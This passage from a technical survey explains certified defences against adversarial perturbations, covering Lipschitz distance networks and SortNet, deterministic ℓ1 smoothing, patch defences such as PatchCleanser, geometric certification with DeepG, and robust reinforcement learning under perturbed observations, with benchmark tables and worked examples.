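Batch normalisation rescales neurons, which would alter the Lipschitz constant, so the network only shifts their outputs to a mean of zero. To make deeper networks trainable, Zhang and colleagues initialise the j-th weight of the j-th neuron to −10. The gap |xⱼ + 10| is then normally the largest, so the layer initially passes its input through unchanged apart from an added constant.

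The smoother distance held back the first results because a layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs can magnify an ℓ∞ change by up to d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, these factors multiply to about 568. Margins are therefore large early in training but are a poor measure of robustness, and they shrink sharply as p rises. The original recipe used a hinge loss with a fixed margin threshold. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that only 1.62% of training images ended up above the threshold. For the rest, minimizing the loss meant increasing the average margin, regardless of the radius to be certified.

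The new loss is mainly cross-entropy at first, which keeps enlarging margins however large they already are. The cross-entropy weight falls to zero as p grows, leaving a hinge loss that applies only to correctly classified images, since misclassified ones are unlikely to become robust so late in training. With the same architecture, the new loss raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.3% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.3%.

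### SortNet

A distance neuron uses only the largest gap. SortNet, from the paper with the black-and-white tasks, sorts all the gaps from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

output = Σ vₖ · (k-th largest of |xᵢ − wᵢ|), where Σ |vₖ| ≤ 1

If no input moves by more than ε, neither does the k-th largest gap, so the weighted sum is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. With v = (1, 0, 0, …), the neuron is a distance neuron. The general definition allows other activations in place of the absolute value, so it also covers MaxMin networks.

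Sorting separately for every neuron takes too much computation during training. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by fixing the weights to a geometric series,

vₖ = (1 − ρ) ρ^(k−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1

and using a random estimate that resembles dropout, the common technique of switching off random neurons during training. The estimate sets each gap to zero with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest gap is the result exactly when it survives and all the larger ones do not. This happens with probability (1 − ρ) ρ^(k−1), which is its weight in the sum, so the estimate is right on average.

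For the gaps 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with ρ = 0.5, the sorted sum is 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.125 · 0.4 = 0.475. The random maximum is 0.6 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, 0.4 an eighth of the time and otherwise 0, so its average is also 0.475. After training, the network can compute the sorted sum exactly, so its certificates are deterministic.

One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 14 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for IBP with Shi and colleagues' training recipe on the same type of graphics card. Certifying the whole test set took 8 seconds.

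### Strong at one radius, weak at others

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. The distance nets use the improved loss. The two ReLU columns come from the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, in which their own method, AD-CERT, had the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU methods on all five tasks.

| Task and radius | Distance net | SortNet | Retuned IBP | AD-CERT |
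|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.93 / 97.95 | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.30 / 40.06 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 12.57 / 11.04 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

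On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than the best ReLU method. Sorting contributes little to that lead, since distance nets trained with the better loss come within 0.4 points of SortNet. Sorting helps more at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but there SortNet performs only about as well as plain IBP. For those two results, Zhang and colleagues also placed a small ordinary network on top of SortNet and certified it with interval bounds. Without that network, SortNet reached 56.67% at 2/255.

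The weak results come from the network's lower accuracy rather than from loose certificates. Its clean accuracy at 2/255 is 67.7%, compared with 79.2% for AD-CERT. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 57.83% at 2/255, so even a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. On TinyImageNet, a perfect verifier would add at most 3.4 points, and the gap to AD-CERT is ten.

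The most likely explanation is that interval bounds need to constrain the ReLU methods less as the radius shrinks. SortNet does not depend on interval bounds in this way, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 everywhere at every radius, and a stronger verifier could certify almost nothing more. A large radius alone does not put SortNet ahead, as MNIST at 0.3 shows.

The lack of convolutions may also reduce accuracy. All these SortNet and distance-net results come from fully connected networks, whose architecture does not take into account which pixels are neighbours. Zhang and colleagues suggested convolutional versions as future work. SortNet still matched the clean accuracy of ReLU networks at 8/255, but the lack of convolutions may matter more where a network could otherwise be more accurate. No experiment has yet separated these causes.

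Melis and colleagues still compared against the 2022 SortNet figures in 2026. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses distance neurons to certify classifiers that work on topological representations of data. Recent work on scaling up Lipschitz networks, such as LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues, uses orthogonal layers and the ℓ2 norm.

### Exact certificates for the ℓ1 norm

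The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all inputs, so the attacker has a total budget to distribute among them. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker with a budget of 4 can switch four colour values from 0 to 1, or shift 1,020 of the 3,072 values by one brightness level each.

Distance neurons do not extend to the ℓ1 norm. A single ℓ1-distance neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ1, but all n neurons in a layer can change by the attacker's full budget at once, so the layer's total change can be n times that budget. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead obtains a Lipschitz bound by averaging the outputs of an arbitrary classifier over structured noise.

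Their noise hides most of the detail in each pixel. Each pixel i gets a random split point sᵢ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ ≥ 0.5 sets the noise level. If sᵢ is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part that contains its value. A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.2 if the split is at 0.4, and 0.6 if the split is at 0.2. If sᵢ is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5 and carries no information.

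Changing pixel i by δᵢ affects its noisy value only if the split falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that at least one pixel's noisy value changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Each class's average score lies between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). If the top class leads by a margin m, the prediction cannot change within an ℓ1 radius of λm.

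Adding up the probabilities is valid even if the split points depend on each other. Levine and Feizi therefore gave each pixel a fixed offset and added the same random number to all the offsets, wrapping around at 2λ. Image files store only 256 brightness levels, so only 2λ · 255 values of that number make a difference. Running the classifier once for each value gives the exact average. This takes 3,091 runs at the highest noise level in their experiments (λ = 6.06).

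The offsets have to differ between pixels. If they were identical, the whole image would be blank in 92% of the runs at this noise level. With different offsets, each pixel is still blank in 92% of the runs, but most runs show some of the image.

Ordinary additive noise does not allow the same shortcut. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if the first of two inputs exceeds the second by more than 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Adding the same random number to both inputs leaves their difference unchanged, so the classifier's average output is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). The average changes by 1 between these points, which are 0.4 apart in ℓ1, but the bound for λ = 0.5 would allow a change of at most 0.4.

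The table compares the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with those of the previous best method, randomized smoothing with uniform noise, whose certificates hold with 99.9% probability.

| ℓ1 radius | Randomized, uniform noise | Deterministic splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

At moderate noise, the gain comes mainly from removing the sampling error. At high noise, most of it comes from a better base classifier. This classifier only has to learn to ignore the value 0.5, whereas additive noise produces a wide range of uninformative values. Certification at the highest noise level took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for the randomized method with 100,000 samples. The deterministic method still needs thousands of forward passes per image, while a Lipschitz network needs one.

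These certificates offer almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes the image by 96 in ℓ1 norm, but the method cannot certify an ℓ1 radius above λ, which is 6.06 at the highest noise level. Levine and Feizi left open whether non-additive noise could give similar certificates for other norms.

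## Certified defences against patches and geometric changes

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. The attacker also chooses the region's location, and the defender knows only its maximum size. This threat model represents stickers and other printed objects, which can fool a classifier without changing the rest of the scene. Rotations and other geometric changes instead alter almost every pixel, but the attacker controls only one or two numbers, such as the angle.

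### Why norm balls fit patches badly

A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 2.4% of the pixels, or 75 of the 3,072 colour values, and each value can change by up to 1. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of √75 ≈ 8.7 to cover any change to the patch, about twenty times the largest radius in the comparisons of orthogonal layers. An ℓ∞ certificate would need a radius of 1. A ball of that size contains every possible image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could be certified.

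In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke two uncertified defences and then developed the first certified defence against patches. One of the uncertified defences, which dampened sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet against a standard 42 × 42 patch attack, but only 14% against an attack designed to overcome it.

The certificate uses interval bound propagation, one patch position at a time. Pixels inside the patch get the interval from 0 to 1, and all others keep their exact values. A 5 × 5 patch has (32 − 5 + 1)² = 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and the prediction is certified if the bounds guarantee that the correct class has the highest score in all 784 cases.

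Training on every patch position took about 46 GPU-hours even for small networks. Using ten random positions per image cut this to under an hour and lowered certified accuracy from 22.0% to 18.6%. The shorter training time made it possible to train a larger network, which reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy. Certification still checked every position, so the guarantee remained sound. The number of positions grows with image size, and the intervals inside the patch are 16 times as wide as those for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Chiang and colleagues thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

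### Certificates from counting

A patch can directly affect only the computations that use the pixels it covers. Suppose a classifier makes separate predictions, each from a small part of the image, and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most k of these parts, it can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading class and give one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by at most 2k. If the lead is above 2k, no such patch can change the result, and this can be proved without analysing the network's weights.

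In derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published a year before their ℓ1 method, each vote comes from a narrow band of the image with everything else blanked out. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 vertical bands of width four, if bands can wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, and each switched vote can cut the lead by two, so the lead must exceed 16. If "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 7, "cat" still wins by 17 to 15 even if all eight touched bands switch to "dog". With 24 votes to 8, the attacker could force a tie. The certificate is deterministic because the method classifies every band instead of a random sample.

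Other defences compute all the local predictions in one pass through a convolutional network designed to have small receptive fields, such as BagNet. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. With fields 17 pixels wide, placed every 8 pixels, a 224 × 224 image has 26 × 26 = 676 local predictions, and a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them.

These predictions are scores, and a single corrupted score could outweigh all the others. Clipped BagNet limits the size of each score, so the counting argument applies again. For each class, PatchGuard removes the window of neighbouring scores that most favours that class, then adds up the rest. If a patch produces an overwhelming score for a wrong class, PatchGuard removes the window containing that score.

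Classifying an image from fragments lowers accuracy. The best earlier certified patch defences had a clean accuracy of about 55% on ImageNet, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended models, according to *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). Salman and colleagues (2022) used vision transformers to classify the bands. A transformer cuts the image into square tiles and can skip the blank ones, so a narrow band takes much less computation than a full image. Smoothing-based patch defences still lose considerable clean accuracy on ImageNet, according to *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

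### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser masks one region of the image at a time, leaving almost all of it for the classifier to use. The masks are chosen so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image, p is 32, and it is enough to use a 6 × 6 grid of masks that are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart.

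The defence then proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the image once with each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting predictions agree with the first, return that label.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

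To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues classify the clean image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs. If all the predictions are correct, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong label.

The proof relies on the mask M that covers the patch. Once M is in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the prediction is correct and stays correct under any second mask. This rules out an error at each step:

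- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because the prediction under M is correct.
- A wrong label cannot pass the second round, because M is one of the second masks and gives the correct label.
- The defence cannot fall back on a wrong majority label. The correct label would then be in the minority, and M would make it pass the second round.

The certificate needs only the classifier's predictions on a finite list of images, so it works for a network of any size or design. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

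| Defence | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8 / 30.3 | – |
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2 / 9.3 | 49.5 / 7.1 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 83.9 / 56.2 | 44.4 / 14.0 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9 / 47.3 | 54.6 / 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 98.7 / 89.1 | 83.9 / 62.1 |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any of the earlier defences. The undefended transformer has 84.8% clean accuracy, and the defence lowers this by less than one point. Much of PatchCleanser's lead comes from a stronger classifier, which the earlier methods could not use.

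The main drawback is computation time. With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 44 milliseconds for PatchGuard. A smaller set of larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. The guarantee also depends on the assumed patch. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares.

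Later defences reuse the masks. *PatchCURE* (2023) also applies them to feature maps inside the network, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of masking in which exactly k masks cover each possible patch, and report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. If the predictions disagree, their defence returns a label that appears exactly k times. That rule alone seems insufficient, because an attacker who controls the other predictions might make a wrong label appear k times too.

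### Training with the masks

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier still classifies it correctly with any two regions hidden. Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their classifiers with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in training images. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha and colleagues, 2023) improved the results further by choosing more harmful occlusions for training.

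Traffic signs are a hard case because one small symbol in the middle often determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on a German dataset of 43 sign types. With a small, normally trained network, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks gave 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs could be certified, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits.

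They then trained the same networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks. Half the time, they drew one mask from the central 4 × 4 positions. The defence and the certification procedure stayed the same, so the proof still applies. The patch covers 2.4% of the image.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% |
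| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The gains are far larger than the sampling error, which is about two points for 2,000 test images. But Saxena and colleagues drew those images from a set of 12,630 and trained each network only once. The baseline also omits the Cutout fine-tuning that PatchCleanser normally includes, so the table shows the benefit of training with occlusions, not whether this method is better than Cutout. All the patches were digital, and the separate tests with real attacks targeted the undefended network.

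### When the image already contains a patch

A test-set certificate starts from a clean image, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. Voting defences can still certify it. If the lead on the received image exceeds 2k, no change confined to a patch can alter the result, and that includes restoring the original pixels. The clean image would therefore have received the same label.

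When a patch has fooled the classifier, PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but Zhou and colleagues proved that it cannot prove to the user that the answer is right. Without the true label, a natural test is whether all the masked predictions agree with the prediction on the unmasked input. A successful attack fails this test because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the unmasked prediction.

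MRCert adds more masks and applies different tests to inputs that appear clean and those that appear patched. On ImageNet, it reached 35.1% certified accuracy on images with patches 16 pixels wide, where PatchCURE certified none. The guarantee assumes that the input is a clean image with at most one patch added.

### Bounding a rotation

To rotate an image by an angle φ, a program finds the point in the original that maps to each pixel of the new image. That point is rarely at the centre of an original pixel, so the program interpolates, usually by taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. As φ changes, the point moves along an arc, which changes the weights and, whenever the point crosses into a new grid cell, the four pixels being averaged. Each pixel of the rotated image is therefore a different nonlinear function of φ.

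All the rotated images lie on a single curve in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A box around this curve is a poor approximation because it includes images in which one pixel has its value from a 2° rotation and its neighbour has its value from a 25° rotation. The box can also be very wide, because a small rotation can turn a pixel near a sharp edge from black to white.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), replaced the box with a lower and an upper line for each pixel, both functions of the angle. Their system, DeepG, computes the lower line in three steps:

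1. It samples some angles and uses linear programming to find the line that stays below the sampled pixel values with the smallest average gap.
2. It bounds how far this line could rise above the true curve between the samples. If the difference between the two has Lipschitz constant L, then on an interval of width w it can exceed its value at the midpoint by at most Lw/2. The program keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound until the result is precise enough.
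3. It lowers the line by the bound from step 2, which makes it valid for every angle.

In their example, one pixel of a handwritten digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. Step 1 gives the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last points. Step 2 finds a possible violation of 0.08, and the program adds a tolerance of 0.02, so the final line is 0.10 lower, at 0.97 − 0.90φ. The same steps work for scaling, shearing and shifts, and for combinations of these with changes in brightness and contrast.

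DeepG passes the lines to the DeepPoly verifier, usually after dividing the range of angles into slices. For rotations of up to 30° either way on MNIST, it certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds on the pixels. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. The networks were trained with both small adversarial pixel changes and randomly transformed images. When a network was trained with neither, DeepG certified 12% for the same shifts.

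### Putting geometric bounds into the loss

DeepG needed 78 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for rotations of up to 10°, far too long for a training loop. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, went back to intervals but cut the range of angles into much thinner slices, so that each box stays small. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the pixel values, so their program can compute them once and reuse them for a whole batch on a graphics card.

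Their method, certified geometric training, draws a random angle θ for each batch and minimises

κ · (loss on the image rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss over all angles from θ − ν to θ + ν)

where ν sets the width of the slice and κ the weight on ordinary accuracy. One slice says nothing about the other angles, but over many batches the slices cover the whole range. After training, the verifier checks every slice, so the certificate holds for the full range.

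The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The certified figures for DeepG come from 100 test images, and those for certified geometric training come from all 10,000.

| Task | Adversarial training, DeepG | Certified geometric training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1 / 86 | 99.1 / 94.2 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 99.1 / 77 | 99.2 / 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2 / 65 | 80.5 / 63.2 |
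| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 68.5 / 39 | 70.1 / 51.0 |

In the third row, certified geometric training also certifies 65% of the 100 images used for DeepG, so its advantage there is nine points of clean accuracy. This gap probably arose because the baseline was also trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. On TinyImageNet, the larger of two networks reached 32.2% clean accuracy and 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 5°.

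Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict steering angles from road images. With ordinary training, its average error was 6.07°, but if the image could rotate by up to 2°, the verifier could not narrow the output below the full 180° range. Certified geometric training reduced the average error to 5.36° and the average width of the certified range to 5.43°. Dropout gave an even lower error, 4.85°, but almost no guarantee. The network was prone to overfitting, and in this case training with interval bounds improved accuracy instead of reducing it.

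In April 2026, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues introduced Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness*. The best line in step 1 must touch at least one sampled point, so Super-DeepG tries all the points in parallel instead of solving a linear program. They also replaced the repeated splitting in step 2 with a fixed grid. Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG and was up to 526 times faster. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the time per image fell from 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds on the hardware they used, or 1.9 seconds with fewer samples.

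As with ℓ∞ training, a network adapts to the geometric bound used in its loss. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, interval bounds certified at most 23% of images for these rotations, no matter how thin the slices were, while Super-DeepG certified 65%. On the network trained with certified geometric training, the two methods certified 63.2% and 63.1%, although Super-DeepG could use slices about 60 times as wide. On a TinyImageNet network with no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues want to verify runway detection for aircraft, but Super-DeepG does not yet support object detectors.

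As with patches, a certificate for a clean image may not help with an already altered one. Interpolation loses detail, so rotating a rotated image back does not recover the original exactly. Fischer, Baader and Vechev point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that proving robustness around the received image therefore does not prove that the original would get the same label. They address this by adding random noise to the angle or shift. Their method works on ImageNet but, like other forms of randomized smoothing, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

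## Reinforcement learning policies under perturbed observations

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy, and receives a reward. Its return is the total reward over an episode, often discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Fooling an agent once can do more damage than making an image classifier mislabel one image, because a single bad action can put the agent in a state from which it cannot recover.

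### An adversary between the world and the policy

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The SA-MDP adds an adversary that replaces the agent's observation of the state s with another state from an allowed set B(s), usually an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around s. The policy chooses its action using the false observation, but the reward and next state depend on that action and the true state. For instance, a self-driving car with a falsified GPS signal may steer into a wall because its actual position differs from the one it observes.

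For a fixed policy, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary decision problem with the rewards negated, so a strongest adversary always exists. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues' counterexample has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, and S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The table shows the returns when the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

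| Memoryless policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay elsewhere (best without an adversary) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A policy can guarantee 100 from S2 and S3 only if it stays regardless of what it observes. If some observation could make it move, the adversary would show that observation in S2 and S3. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1, where the coin flip earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for another definition of optimality or policies that use the history of observations.

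### Three kinds of guarantee

- An action certificate proves that no allowed observation changes the agent's action in a given state.
- A policy-shift bound limits how far the action, or the probability distribution over actions, can move. It suits continuous actions such as motor forces, which almost any change in the input alters slightly.
- A return certificate proves that the return over an episode stays above some value.

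If the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, certifying the action at every step also certifies the return, because the attacker cannot change the course of the episode. If even one action is uncertified, this guarantee can fail. Suppose a robot needs 100 steps to cross a bridge and receives a reward of 1 for each step it completes. The verifier certifies every action except the third, where a wrong move sends the robot over the edge. Although 99% of the actions are certified, the guaranteed return is only 2, because the 97 later certificates apply to states the robot never reaches if it falls.

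Finding the worst return requires following every action the attacker might cause. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are up to mⁿ episodes, or about a million for two actions and 20 steps.

A policy-shift bound does imply a return certificate, but a very weak one. Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest adversary can lower the return by at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

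where R is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest change the adversary can cause in the probability of any set of actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, while the return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore useless once the adversary can shift probabilities by about half a percentage point.

The environment also affects how much harm a perturbation can do. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. The routes are equally good without an attacker, but on the dangerous one even a slight change of direction can be fatal.

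### Training with bounds on action values

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, meaning the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts well. The agent takes the action with the highest value. SA-DQN, the version by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to ordinary Q-learning:

1. Find the best action at the true state.
2. Use a linear relaxation combined with interval bounds to compute the largest lead that any other action could gain over it within B(s).
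3. Penalise that lead until it falls below a small negative number.

Certified training for policies with discrete actions treats the best action as the correct label. For continuous actions, the penalty is an upper bound on how far a perturbed observation can move the action or its distribution. As with classifiers, training starts without the penalty and then gradually raises the perturbation radius ε.

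RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes into account how much a changed action would matter. For the action a that the agent took and each alternative y, let D be the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or 0 if it does not. IBP gives a lower bound for a and an upper bound for y, and the penalty is

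D · max(0, upper bound of y − lower bound of a + D/2)

Suppose action a has value 5 and lower bound 4.2. An alternative with value 3 and upper bound 3.9 adds a penalty of 2 · (3.9 − 4.2 + 1) = 1.4. Another with value 4.9 and upper bound 5.7 overlaps far more but adds only 0.1 · (5.7 − 4.2 + 0.05) ≈ 0.16, because choosing it would barely reduce the agent's return. SA-DQN would put most of its penalty on this harmless alternative.

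The overlap penalty is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Oikarinen and colleagues also built a strict upper bound, but *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), which extends RADIAL-DQN, uses the overlap penalty because it works better in practice.

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, looks beyond the current step. It uses network bounds to find the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state s′, and trains a second value network towards the target

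reward + γ · (lowest worst-case value among those actions at s′)

If the reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the attacker can make the policy take an action worth either 10 or 2, the target is 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8. The policy learns to prefer actions with both a high worst-case value and a high ordinary value, and an extra penalty stabilises its choices in the states that matter most. An exact solution to this recursion would give a valid lower bound on the return under attack. In practice, a neural network learns the solution from samples, so the result is an estimate and does not certify the return.

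*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduces CARRL, which changes how a trained agent chooses actions without changing its training. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over all states consistent with the observation, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. For example, it prefers an action worth between 3 and 5 to one worth between 1 and 7. In a pole-balancing task, random noise lowered an ordinary DQN's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. The network had two layers of four neurons. The follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), left continuous actions as an open question. The bounds are sound for the network's value estimates, but they do not bound the return under repeated attack, because the estimates assume no later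 interference.

### Results on games and simulated robots

The table gives average results from Oikarinen and colleagues on four Atari games at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The "greedy worst case" estimates the lowest possible return by following, at each step, the lowest-valued action that the network bounds cannot rule out.

| Game | Agent | Clean return | Return under PGD | Greedy worst case | Certified actions |
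|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

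An ordinary DQN's score fell to −21 on Pong, the lowest possible, to 0 on Freeway and RoadRunner, and to about 30 on BankHeist. Robust training reduced clean return little or not at all, in contrast to certified training on CIFAR-10, but the perturbation radius here is small and the games have few actions.

SA-DQN on RoadRunner is a real example of the bridge problem. PGD barely lowers its return and 60% of its actions are certified, but the greedy search finds a zero-reward episode that the bounds cannot rule out. The bounds therefore cannot guarantee a positive return, although a real attacker may be unable to force that episode. On Pong, RADIAL-DQN has fewer certified actions than SA-DQN but the same greedy worst case. Under PGD with a perturbation size of 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still scored 21, while SA-DQN fell to −19.75.

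For continuous control, Zhang and colleagues tested PPO, a common algorithm that learns a probability distribution over actions, on simulated robots. The table gives the return without an attack, then under the strongest of five attacks. The perturbation radius applies to normalised sensor readings.

| Task and ℓ∞ radius | PPO | SA-PPO, trained with attacks | SA-PPO, trained with network bounds |
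|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Both versions of SA-PPO penalise changes in the action distribution, but one estimates the largest change with an attack and the other computes an upper bound on it. The attack-based version was more robust on all three tasks. The network bounds certify only a limit on how much the policy can change, and none of these agents has a certified return. Training PPO on attacked observations failed badly. With attacks on half the steps, its return on Hopper with unperturbed observations was only 174.

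### Certifying the return with CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) claims the first certificates for an agent's return. All its guarantees are probabilistic because it uses randomized smoothing, while action certificates from network bounds are deterministic. The threat model allows the observation to change by at most ε in ℓ2 norm at every step.

To certify an action, CROP averages each action's value over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. It then computes the certified radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula for classifiers, using the rescaled values of the best and second-best actions in place of the class probabilities. In Pong, the radius grows as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and shrinks as it moves away, which suggests that uncertified actions are often ones that make little difference.

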